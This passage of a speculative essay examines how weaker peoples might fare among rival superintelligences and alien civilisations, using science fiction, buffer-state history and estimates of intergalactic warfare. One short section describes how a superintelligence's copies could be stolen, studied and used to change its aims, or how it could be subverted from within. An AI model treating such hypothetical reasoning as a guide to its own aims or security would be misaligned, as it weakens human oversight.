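E. E. Smith's Lensman novels, which began with *Galactic Patrol* (1937), have a more generous patron. The Arisians, an ancient people with enormous mental powers, are at war with the equally ancient Eddorians. The Arisians give honest human officers the Lens, a telepathic device that nobody can forge and that helps keep much of the galaxy safe and law-abiding. They have also secretly bred humans for many generations to produce five children who can destroy the Eddorians. The Arisians mean well and their plan works, but the children's ancestors never knew that anyone had planned their marriages.

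A superintelligence may also protect something to keep a rival from having it. In Simmons's sequels, the Core had tried to destroy the Earth, but other powers, whose nature the characters barely understand, moved it to the Magellanic Cloud first. They eventually return it. The move saved the planet but did little for the people who had lived there, who lost their home and had to settle elsewhere. For centuries, nearly all of their descendants believed that the Earth no longer existed.

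In J. R. R. Tolkien's fantasy *The Lord of the Rings* (1954–55), rivalry distracts a powerful being. Sauron watches the armies of the men he thinks may use the Ring against him, while two hobbits carry it into his own country. The plan relies on his limited attention. A superintelligence might be able to run extra copies of itself to watch the weak, in which case a war with an equal would do much less to protect them.

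War between equals can also do terrible damage to bystanders. In the American television series *Babylon 5* (1993–98), two ancient species, the Vorlons and the Shadows, disagree about how younger peoples ought to develop. Both claim to be helping them. When the quarrel becomes an open war, the Vorlons destroy whole planets on which the Shadows have influence, and the Shadows do the same to planets under Vorlon influence. A few Shadow agents on a planet are enough to make it a target, even if its inhabitants have not chosen a side. The younger peoples end the war by refusing to follow either species. This works because the two sides care about winning an argument, and it would not have stopped rivals fighting over resources such as metal or sunlight.

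The biblical Book of Job is an older story in which people are the stake in a dispute between two powers. Satan claims that Job worships God only because God has made him prosperous, and God lets Satan test the claim. Job loses his animals, his servants and his ten children, but he keeps his faith, so God wins the argument. Afterwards God gives him twice as many animals as before and ten more children. The first ten children are not brought back, although neither God nor Satan had anything against them.

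Rivalry can also force a kind superintelligence to behave like a greedy one. Without competitors, it can leave the asteroids and most of the sunlight alone, but if a rival might turn them into weapons, it may have to take them first. Sparing resources for the weak then requires a larger sacrifice than the small one Christiano counted on, because the rival may use whatever is left.

### Patrons and proxies

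Two powers that could badly hurt each other have a reason not to fight directly, and often support weaker allies against each other instead. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a declared war, partly because both had nuclear weapons. In Angola, which became independent in 1975, the Soviet Union and Cuba backed one side in a civil war and the United States and South Africa backed another. The fighting continued, with interruptions, until 2002, more than a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved.

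A client gets weapons, money and advice that it could not have produced itself, and sometimes survives only because of them. But a patron that mainly wants to wear down a rival may prefer a long stalemate to a quick peace, and can keep supplying just enough help to prevent defeat while the client's people suffer most of the deaths. A patron can also lose interest once the rivalry ends, leaving its client with a large army and many enemies.

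The problem gets worse as the capability gap grows. A human government can at least read its patron's newspapers and guess what the patron wants. A people serving a superintelligence might not understand the war, or even know they were taking part in one. Pham, for instance, works for Old One against the Blight without knowing how many of his memories are his own.

### A god with one rule

The Eschaton, the superintelligence in Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), also works through human agents, though its rivals do not yet exist. It arises in the late twenty-first century, and Blaschke explains that this happens too quickly for humans to notice at the time. Fourmilab's *Books by Stross, Charles* recounts that nine-tenths of the Earth's population disappears overnight. The Eschaton has moved them to planets scattered over thousands of light-years and left them machines that can make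 almost anything, along with a message. The message denies that the Eschaton is their god and ends with a law: "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

Violating causality means making an effect come before its cause, for example by sending a message into the past. The Eschaton's historic light cone contains every place and time from which something travelling no faster than light could have affected its development. Somebody who travelled back into that region with a time machine could prevent the Eschaton from ever existing. The Eschaton knows this is possible because it sends information into the past as part of its own thinking.

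The Eschaton enforces its law with asteroid impacts and exploding suns. In the novel, the New Republic, a repressive state that keeps its subjects at roughly a nineteenth-century level of technology, sends a fleet to fight the Festival, a civilisation of uploaded minds visiting one of the Republic's colonies. The admirals plan to travel along a loop in time and arrive before their enemy is ready. Martin Springfield, an engineer who secretly works for the Eschaton, puts a sixteen-microsecond error into the ships' drive software. The fleet arrives too late for the plan to work, and the Festival's defences destroy it.

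Unlike people at the mercy of the TechnoCore, humans under the Eschaton know what will get them killed. They are free to do anything else, including oppress one another. The Eschaton does not help the New Republic's subjects or protect the colony from the Festival, which destroys the colony's economy and government within days by offering people whatever they want in return for something it has not heard before. Crooked Timber's *Why you should read Charles Stross* (2009) observes that people in this universe fight for liberty rather than resources, because freedom is the only thing in short supply.

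A civilisation can also obey the law much more easily than each of its members can. If the admirals had succeeded, the Eschaton might have punished whole planets of people who had no vote and had never heard of the plan. Springfield's sabotage spares them but kills many of the fleet's sailors. The Eschaton may have used him because he was the gentlest means available, or only because using him took the least effort.

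### What a superintelligence has to fear

The Eschaton can blow up stars, but it has to watch every planet where someone might build a time machine. This suggests that a superintelligence could be less secure than the weaker peoples around it.

A superintelligence that can remove only one threat will usually choose the one most likely to destroy it, which is another superintelligence. The Blight goes to great trouble to kill Old One while still regarding humans as microbes. Weaker peoples become targets mainly when they could give rise to something stronger. In Stross's sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), a human movement called the ReMastered wants to build a god to replace the Eschaton, which gives the Eschaton a reason to fear people who could never hurt it themselves.

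A superintelligence that runs on computers also faces dangers that humans and other animals currently do not, because its mind can be copied. A thief who steals a copy gains everything the superintelligence knows. The thief can also test arguments, tricks and damaging software on the copy until something works, then use that against the original.

Copies make a superintelligence harder to destroy, because an enemy has to find them all, but they also give the enemy more chances to capture one and study it. Suppose a superintelligence keeps a thousand copies in different places, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being captured. The chance that the enemy captures every copy is practically zero, but the chance that it captures at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the enemy learns from a captured copy how to change the superintelligence's aims, all thousand copies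 may survive but serve the enemy.

It can also be subverted from within, as the TechnoCore is when Severn reveals its location. A mind made of many parts has to trust them, and the parts may come to want different things, especially if they are far apart and think quickly.

Finally, a superintelligence can lose its place to a better one. Auramo notes that the Ultimate Intelligence would destroy earlier AIs as well as the human race, so the Ultimates are building a machine that would destroy them. Sable can delay building a successor because it has no competitors. A superintelligence with rivals may fall behind if it stops improving, but if it hurries, it may create a successor with different aims. Humans living among superintelligences would not face this choice, because they would already have fallen behind.

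None of this proves that the weak are safer. A superintelligence has far better defences than humans and can foresee dangers they would never notice. If the Eschaton fought an equal, humans could easily die without being anyone's target. In human history, the countries that disappeared over the last two centuries were mostly weak ones. Germany and Japan are some evidence that the weak can be safer, since they lost their independence in 1945 after becoming strong enough to frighten most of the world into uniting against them.

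### What happens to countries between rivals

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied those disappearances in *State Death* (2007). She examined about two hundred states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, and counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. About a third of them died, roughly three-quarters of those violently. Nearly all of the approximately fifty violent deaths happened before the end of 1945.

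Fazal applied methods also used in medical research to compare the survival of buffer states, which lie between two rivals, with that of other states. If rivals reliably prevented each other's conquests, buffer states should have lasted at least as long as others. She found that they were considerably more likely to lose their independence by force. Her explanation is that each rival might be content to leave the buffer state independent, but neither can trust the other to do so.

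For example, suppose a country would lose 2 units of welfare by occupying its small neighbour and 10 if its rival occupied the neighbour first. The country gains nothing from the occupation except keeping its rival out. It should still invade if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival is about to do so. This is Liu's chain of suspicion with a third party as the victim. The small neighbour cannot prevent the invasion by proving that it is peaceful, because the two rivals fear each other rather than the neighbour.

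Some buffer states survive. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave its central region alone. Siam stayed independent, although by 1909 it had given up large territories to both empires. Rivals may also settle their differences at the buffer's expense, as Prussia, Austria and Russia did when they divided Poland in three stages between 1772 and 1795.

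After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against conquest, which the United States strongly supported. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition restored it within seven months. Powerful states still interfered with weaker ones, but they tended to replace governments instead of taking over countries, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. Hungary survived as a state, but its people were not secure, because the Soviet Union had decided who would rule them.

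Rivalry may partly explain why conquest declined during the Cold War, when each superpower had to worry about the other's reaction. Nuclear weapons probably made both more careful. But the European powers were also intense rivals before 1914, when conquest was common, so rivalry can't be the whole explanation. If the norm against conquest explains most of the decline, that gives some support to Bostrom's view that the strong may develop rules that cover the weak. The support is limited, because the norm had a powerful sponsor and Russia has broken it by annexing parts of Ukraine.

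The comparison with superintelligences has serious limits, because states differ far less in ability than humans and superintelligences would. The people of a small country are as intelligent as their invaders and can use the same weapons. They can hide, strike and sabotage, which makes conquest difficult and gives small countries something to bargain with. A superintelligence could probably occupy a human planet much more easily. Its rivals would then have more reason to fear that it would occupy the planet first, and less reason to value humans as allies.

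The loss would also be harder to reverse. Fazal's dead states lost their independence, but most of their people survived, and some of those states later returned. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795 but returned in 1918 because millions of people still thought of themselves as Poles.

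## Whether the strong could strike the weak across space

Poland's conquerors were its neighbours and could invade by land. A superintelligence in another planetary system would have to send its weapons across light-years, and one in another galaxy across millions of light-years. Liu's hunters do this easily because he gave them weapons that can destroy a star from far away. Known physics permits weapons almost as destructive, but moving targets are hard to hit from such distances.

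In March 2026 Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded a talk about a war between galaxies, drawing on an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. The attacker is in Andromeda and the defender is in the Milky Way, 2.5 million light-years away. Each side uses the energy of its whole galaxy and has invented every useful technology, but neither can travel or signal faster than light. Millidge and Wiblin conclude that such a war would be strongly defence-dominant, meaning that attacking would take far more resources than defending. Their conclusion assumes that the defender has prepared, which no civilisation with a single planet has done.

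### Lasers

A laser gives no warning, because the first light that could reveal the attack is the attack itself. Wiblin supposes that the attacker combines beams from a huge number of stars and aims 10³⁵ watts at one planet. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need

10³² J / 10³⁵ W = 0.001 s.

(The talk gives a few microseconds instead of a millisecond, but that would take the entire output of a galaxy.)

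Real beams spread, and an unsigned online critique of Millidge, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, treats this as his biggest mistake. If light of wavelength λ leaves a mirror of diameter *D*, then after a distance *L* it covers a spot with a radius of about

1.22 λ*L* / *D*.

For infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre and a mirror 1,000 kilometres across, the spot at 2.5 million light-years has a radius of about 29 million kilometres. To reduce that radius to 300 kilometres, the attacker would need a mirror, or a set of linked mirrors, about 10¹¹ metres across, roughly two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique gives a required aperture at least a thousand times wider, but its own formula does not support that figure.

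The Earth would be destroyed even though the light spreads out. With the smaller mirrors, the planet would still catch about one part in twenty million of the light, or 5 × 10²⁷ of the 10³⁵ watts. That is enough to boil the oceans in about a second and break up the planet in under six hours.

Another objection in the critique is that lasers scattered across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle, since a signal takes up to 100,000 years to cross it. The delay matters if the target keeps changing course, but against a planet the lasers could follow a timetable set long before, and their beams would only have to overlap.

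Aiming is a bigger difficulty. The attacker sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Suppose that just after the attacker's last observation, an artificial habitat drifting between the stars changes its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace. If nothing else pulls on it, it will be about 160 billion kilometres from its predicted position when the beam arrives, more than a thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To be sure of hitting it, the attacker would have to cover about thirty million spots of the size calculated above. A wider beam would need fewer spots but would be less intense.

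The Earth cannot dodge like this, because its orbit is predictable over the five million years that the attacker has to look ahead. Wiblin's claim that the orbit is predictable billions of years in advance is too strong, since small errors in predicting a planet's position grow enormously over about a hundred million years.

### Projectiles

A relativistic kill vehicle is a solid object that strikes its target at a large fraction of the speed of light. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) calculates that at 90 per cent of light speed, each kilogram would carry as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT, rising to 131 megatons at 99 per cent. A thousand-tonne vehicle at the higher speed would hit the Earth with roughly the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

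Unlike a beam, a projectile can carry sensors and small engines and correct its course as it approaches. But light from the launch arrives first. If the projectile starts *L* light-years away and travels at a fraction *v* of light speed, the longest possible warning in years is *L*(1/*v* − 1). From Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed, that is

2,500,000 × (1/0.9 − 1) = 278,000 years,

slightly more than the 250,000 that Wiblin gives. A defender who misses the launch gets much less. The table shows the warning according to how far away the projectile was when it gave off the light that revealed it.

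| Speed, as a share of light speed | 2.5 million light-years | 1,000 light-years | One light-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 million years | 1,000 years | 1 hour |
| 90% | 278,000 years | 111 years | 6.7 minutes |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 10 years | 36 seconds |

The defender can deflect the projectile without destroying it. Space is so empty that a small sideways push will usually make the projectile miss everything, and a laser can give that push by boiling material off one side. The same laser can blind the projectile's sensors so that it cannot steer back.

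According to the critique, this is probably not easy. Its example is a projectile of a billion kilograms, one light-hour away, travelling at 90 per cent of light speed towards a target 100 kilometres wide. The projectile would arrive in about 4,000 seconds, so a sideways speed of 25 metres per second would make it miss. Giving it that speed would take about 10²⁰ joules by the critique's estimate, but the attacker would have needed at least 10²⁶ joules to launch it, a million times as much.

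The example also makes defence look too easy. Light from the projectile takes 3,600 of the 4,000 seconds to arrive, leaving the defender 400 seconds to respond, and its beam needs nearly half of that time to reach the projectile. The push must therefore be almost twenty times stronger. The defender still uses far less energy than the attacker, but only if its lasers can deliver all that energy within a few minutes, so it would be much better off detecting the projectile light-years away.

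An attacker could try to prevent this by sending cold, dark projectiles that split into swarms near their targets, or by sending too many for the defender's lasers to handle. One reader of the talk pointed out that a civilisation with a billion-year lead might have overwhelming numbers. If deflecting a projectile takes a ten-thousandth of the energy needed to launch it, an attacker with more than ten thousand times the defender's energy could still win, and a galaxy-spanning civilisation has about a hundred billion times the energy of one that uses a single star.

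### Fleets and self-copying probes

Wiblin considers the need to slow down on arrival the great weakness of an invading fleet. A braking rocket points its exhaust at its destination, so the defender might see the glow for thousands of years. The ships must also carry their braking fuel from home. According to the critique, they could brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail to drag against the thin gas between galaxies, but the sail would give off radiation that the defender could see. Wiblin thinks fleets would be useful only late in a war, after bombardment had ruined the defender.

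*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* presents small, self-copying probes as a greater threat. The probes would mine asteroids in the target galaxy and use the materials against it. In the paper's example, each probe produces ten copies in 5,000 years, so a million probes become 10¹⁷ in 55,000 years, far more than the number of stars in the Milky Way. The paper concludes that a defence has to intercept every probe.

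A defender who keeps watching after the probes land could still stop them. Suppose each surviving probe makes ten copies of itself, and the defender finds and destroys 95 per cent of each generation before it can copy itself. Out of a hundred probes, five survive and make fifty copies. The next generation has about twenty-five, and the swarm soon dies out. The swarm grows only if the defender finds fewer than nine in ten. A civilisation that does not patrol its asteroids would find none.

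The attacker also has to rely on its machines for a very long time. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take 25 million years to arrive from Andromeda, and cosmic rays would corrupt its memory throughout the journey. If each copy has a 99.9 per cent chance of being perfect, a line of probes has only a 37 per cent chance of still matching the original after a thousand generations (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Probes that lose the instruction to kill can put all their resources into copying, so they may outbreed those that keep it. A civilisation that sent such a swarm might end up with a galaxy full of machines that no longer attacked its enemies, or that endangered the civilisation itself.

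### Holes in a fog

Wiblin advises a galaxy-spanning civilisation to leave its planets and spread out. It should take hydrogen from its stars and share it among billions of habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years and changing course at random. Sensors should extend far beyond the galaxy's edge, with clouds of dust to damage incoming projectiles and light them up. The civilisation should also hunt for enemy probes and hide enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack. Wiblin quotes Millidge, who says attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog."

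Spreading out wastes some energy, as Wiblin mentions, and could also slow a superintelligence's thinking, which is why Stross's great minds rarely travel. A mind that fits around one star would be faster, but a single attack could kill it. A civilisation that spread out would still give off waste heat, as the critique notes, which would reveal that somebody lived in the galaxy but not where each habitat would be millions of years later. The critique rightly rejects Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind a black hole, because a black hole's gravity bends light around itself and concentrates it on the far side.

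If the defence works, a conqueror would lose more than it gained. A machine that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by using up its own galaxy than by fighting for a neighbouring one. Wiblin expects each galaxy to end up belonging to whoever settled it first. He allows that some attackers might hate a civilisation enough to fight anyway, but thinks that even they could often get what they wanted with fewer resources by negotiating.

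The critique calls this result circular, because Millidge assumes two equal sides when most meetings would be unequal. The objection is fair if the result is meant to cover every meeting between civilisations, but it does not refute the narrower claim about equals. Wiblin himself stresses that humans are far from such equality. He thinks a galaxy-spanning civilisation could map the Earth's surface from its own galaxy and destroy everything on it with one well-aimed beam.

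Defence dominance therefore limits wars among the strong but leaves the weak exposed, and may even put them in more danger. Korhonen argued that an attacker would have to fear punishment by civilisations it had not detected. But if nobody can seriously hurt a well-scattered civilisation in another galaxy, punishing one would ruin the punisher, so a superintelligence that destroyed a weaker people might have little to fear. Norms among the strong would then need some support other than the threat of war.

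Korhonen gave further reasons why aliens would leave humans alone, according to Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* (2016). Aliens who wanted raw materials could get them from the asteroids and giant planets without a fight. Humans would also be hard to exterminate, like ants in a house, and the survivors could learn from the invaders' technology and retaliate. The point about materials is a good one, but it doesn't apply to Liu's hunters, who kill to remove a future threat. The point about survivors applies to an attacker who wants the planet intact, but a beam that boiled the oceans would leave no survivors.

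### "Colder Wars"

In *Colder wars* (2009), the American essayist Gwern Branwen argues that first strikes in space are nearly certain. In the early nuclear age, he says, a surprise attack seemed tempting because it could come from many directions at once, do unbearable damage, meet no effective defence and leave no time to respond. He thinks all four conditions hold even more strongly in space, where an attacker could throw asteroids, comets or small moons at a planet.

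In his view, science fiction hides this by making space battles resemble naval ones. He prefers the reasoning of Bean, a child strategist in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Shadow*. Bean points out that Earth's defenders could beat ninety-nine of a hundred squadrons and still lose their cities to the last one, and concludes that the only sensible strategy is to attack the enemy's home world first.

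An attacker might use the planet's own comets. Tens of thousands of bodies more than 100 kilometres wide orbit in the Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, and many more lie in the Oort Cloud much further out. A comet with the mass of Halley's, about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, would hit the Earth at perhaps 50 kilometres per second. Its energy would be

½ × 2.5 × 10¹⁴ × 50,000² ≈ 3 × 10²³ joules,

which is again close to that of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

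An attack with a comet would be slower and harder to hide than it sounds. To make a comet fall from 40 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the attacker would have to slow it by nearly four kilometres per second. This would take at least as much energy as humanity now uses in about three years, and the comet would then take about 45 years to fall. An attack from the far Oort Cloud would need roughly a thousandth of the energy, but the fall would take about two million years. An attacker who feared a technological explosion could hardly wait that long, and a faster attack would need a very noticeable push.

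*Colder Wars* also considers the case for the defence. Telescopes can see spacecraft from very far away, and a planet can have bigger lasers, thicker armour and better cooling than any fleet. Branwen replies that an asteroid can also carry lasers, dug into its surface, and only has to survive until it hits. He admits that it isn't clear which side has the advantage, so his claim that pre-emptive strikes are "nigh-guaranteed" is much stronger than his argument supports. He also says that blowing up a billion tonnes of fast-moving ice still leaves a billion tonnes of it. This is a good objection to a last-minute defence, but if the defenders break up the ice years earlier, most of the pieces will drift far enough apart to miss the planet.

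His best argument is that an attack across space may be hard to trace. On Earth, satellites can trace a missile to the country that launched it, and the fallout from a hidden bomb can reveal who made its nuclear material, so a government expects retaliation if it uses a nuclear weapon. But if a comet from a people's own Kuiper Belt destroys their planet, the survivors may not know whom to punish. An attacker could even steal a comet from a second civilisation and throw it at a third, so that the third takes revenge on the second.

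This weakens Korhonen's kind of deterrence, since unseen witnesses cannot punish an attacker they cannot identify. An attacker can hide best in a crowded galaxy, because if the victim has only one neighbour, everybody will know whom to suspect. Branwen's attacks work mainly against planets, and both he and Millidge think that anyone who stays on a planet is in serious danger, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

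### Near neighbours and distant ones

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish futurist, argues that war looks likely on some scales but not on others. Everything in Earth orbit is close together, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous there. If a missile takes months to travel between two groups, each has months to move out of the way. The table shows what a laser's target gains if it changes its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker observes it, ignoring any gravity that would pull it back.

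| Distance from attacker | Time from observation to hit | Distance from predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 metres |
| Mars, at 225 million km | 25 minutes | 1.5 km |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 270,000 km |
| 1,000 light-years | 2,000 years | 63 million km |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion km |

A habitat ten kilometres wide would gain nothing from this against a laser on the Moon or Mars, but it could escape one at the nearest star. At short range, spreading out can help. According to an article in the magazine Inkstick about Ukraine's use of Starlink, networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit towards the defence. An enemy can still hit any one satellite, but the network survives.

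Sandberg's point bears on a dispute about whether humans should settle space. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that colonising space might make human extinction more likely. An academic article by Torres from the same year argues that settlers scattered among the stars would evolve into different species, with different religions, politics and even emotions. They would be too far apart for any government to keep the peace between them, and each would fear the others' weapons. They would live in the permanent insecurity that Hobbes expected among people without a ruler. Torres therefore wants to delay settlement for as long as possible.

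Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that natural selection produced aggression and that minds that no longer evolve biologically would leave it behind. This is his weakest reply, because settlers in a Hobbesian trap could attack one another out of fear, even if they were not aggressive by nature.

Ćirković also criticises Torres's mention of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, equivalent to converting the entire mass of more than three thousand Suns into energy. He knows of no process that could release so much. But an attacker could kill the inhabitants without scattering the stars. Boiling the oceans of a hundred billion Earths would take about 4 × 10³⁸ joules, which a galaxy's stars give off in ten seconds. The attacker's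 main problem would be delivering that energy to peoples who had moved.

He is more convincing about motives. He argues that robbery between the stars would rarely be worthwhile, because the voyage is so expensive, the defenders could destroy what the robbers came for, and billions of other stars would be unguarded. Fanatics who wanted to spread a faith could send it by radio. He thinks a planetary system's defenders would have an overwhelming advantage unless there were a "huge technological imbalance", which he considers very unlikely between two groups of human descendants but possible between humans and aliens. That exception covers a weaker people facing a superintelligence, so his argument may reassure settlers about one another but not about anyone much stronger.

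He adds that refusing to settle space would not prevent people from growing apart, because minds could become just as diverse on Earth, where their enemies could reach them much more easily. If Torres were right about how readily factions attack, people who stayed on Earth would also be an easy target for aliens.

Part of the dispute comes from treating all distances alike. People in distant star systems would have more time to become different from each other, and so perhaps more reason to fear each other, but they would also find it harder to attack. Colonists on Mars and the asteroids would probably stay much more like people on Earth, but they would be within easy range of attack. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, whom Nautilus cites, hopes the colonies' fragility will keep the peace, since a hole in one dome could kill thousands. But people under a dome also have a strong reason to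 shoot first if they expect an attack.

Torres's worry about suffering is better supported than the worry about extinction. Suppose each colony has a 20 per cent chance of dying in a war, independently of the others. With ten colonies, the chance that all of them die is only about one in ten million, compared with one in five for a single colony. But the expected number of destroyed colonies rises from 0.2 to 2. Settlement could therefore make human extinction much less likely and still lead to many more deaths in war.

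### How quickly one civilisation could spread

A superintelligence could cross the distance between galaxies. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how a civilisation not much more advanced than ours might send probes that far. It would take Mercury apart and build solar collectors from the material. The first collectors would power the mining for the next ones, so the project would speed up and finish within decades. The collectors would then power electromagnetic launchers to fire self-copying probes straight at other galaxies.

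Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the launches would need only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours. More than a hundred million galaxies are within reach at half the speed of light, and about four billion at 99 per cent. The others recede too fast as the universe expands. Six hours of the Sun's output is about 8 × 10³⁰ joules. Divided among four billion galaxies, that is enough to accelerate nearly four tonnes per galaxy to 99 per cent of light speed, if no energy is wasted.

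The plan assumes that small machines can survive the journey, brake, and build an industry from raw rock, which nobody has shown. If they can, a civilisation could go from one planet to millions of galaxies without first spreading across its own. Wiblin's patchwork would then depend largely on who launched first. Latecomers would find the nearby galaxies occupied, and defence dominance would protect the occupiers.

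The possibility of travel between galaxies also makes the absence of alien visitors harder to explain. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* estimates that a wave of settlement would cross the Milky Way in two to ten million years. In the Earth's 4.5 billion years, a civilisation could have crossed it hundreds of times. Before Armstrong and Sandberg, one could explain the absence of visitors by supposing that civilisations are so rare that the Milky Way has had no others. Their calculation means that civilisations in millions of other galaxies could also have reached us, if they had started early enough.

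### Expanding aliens

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness* (2021), the American economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues suggested that such settlers exist but have not reached us yet. They distinguished quiet civilisations, which are hard to see, from loud ones, which expand steadily, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there.

The argument starts from how early humans seem to have arrived. Suppose life has to pass *n* very unlikely steps to reach the human stage, such as the origin of life and the first complex cells. The chance that life on a planet has passed them all by time *t* then rises roughly as *tⁿ*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has about a million times the chance. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so nearly all advanced life should appear around them in the distant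 future. Yet humans appeared when the universe was less than 14 billion years old.

If "loud" civilisations, which expand quickly and visibly change the space they control, will fill the universe fairly soon, peoples like us can appear only before they do. This would explain why humans have appeared so early in the universe's history. Hanson and his colleagues fitted a model with three parameters: the number of hard steps in the evolution of advanced life, how often loud civilisations arise, and how fast they expand. They estimated that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies. They also estimated that humans or their descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

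We could overlook aliens occupying half the universe if they expanded fast, because, like a fast projectile, they would arrive soon after their light. If a civilisation a billion light-years away expands at half the speed of light, an observer here can see it for a billion years before it arrives. At 99 per cent of light speed, the observer has only ten million years. Slower expansion would leave more places from which a young civilisation could see the aliens, so Hanson and colleagues took our failure to see any as evidence that they expand fast.

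The estimates depend on that reasoning and on the premise that humans appeared surprisingly early. If planets around small stars are usually uninhabitable, perhaps because young stars of this kind strip away their air, humans are not so early and there is less need for a deadline to explain this. The model also assumes that loud civilisations never stop expanding or die out, and that astronomers would recognise their work.

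If the model is roughly right, weaker peoples can arise only where the strong have not yet arrived, so they exist only because of distance. The model also makes a dark forest unlikely. Hanson and his colleagues calculated that humans should expect even one other civilisation ever to have been active in the Milky Way only if fewer than about one quiet civilisation in ten thousand becomes loud. For the galaxy to be full of hidden hunters, nearly all of them would have to stay hidden for a very long time.

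### What our survival shows

Wiblin regards the Earth's survival as good evidence that no murderous galaxy-spanning civilisation lives nearby. But people whose planets have been destroyed can't observe anything, so all observers will find that they have survived.

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad helps to show why survival can still count as evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but his survival still needs an explanation, and he can reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, suppose every young civilisation survives in a safe universe, but only one in a hundred survives in a hostile one. If humanity counts as a randomly chosen young civilisation, its survival multiplies the odds in favour of the safe universe by a hundred.

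The number of peoples matters too. If the hostile universe produced a hundred times as many young peoples as the other, both would contain the same number of survivors. Someone who knew only that they belonged to a surviving people could not tell which universe they were in. Philosophers disagree about which of these ways of counting is correct, so nobody can infer a firm probability of attack from Earth's history.

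What would provoke an attack also matters. The Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, and astronomers elsewhere could have recognised it as a likely sign of life. A nearby civilisation that destroyed every living planet would have had plenty of time to destroy ours, so our survival is fairly strong evidence against that kind of attacker, but not against one that strikes only at technology.

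Humans have been sending radio signals for little more than a century, so even the earliest have travelled only about 120 light-years, and most were very faint. An attacker more than about 60 light-years away could not yet have detected one and hit the Earth, even with a weapon that travels at the speed of light. Only a few thousand of the Milky Way's stars are nearer than that. Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is unlikely because none has happened in the past billion. If the risk were constant, that record would suggest a chance of about one in a million, but an attacker that waits for radio signals has had hardly any time to respond.
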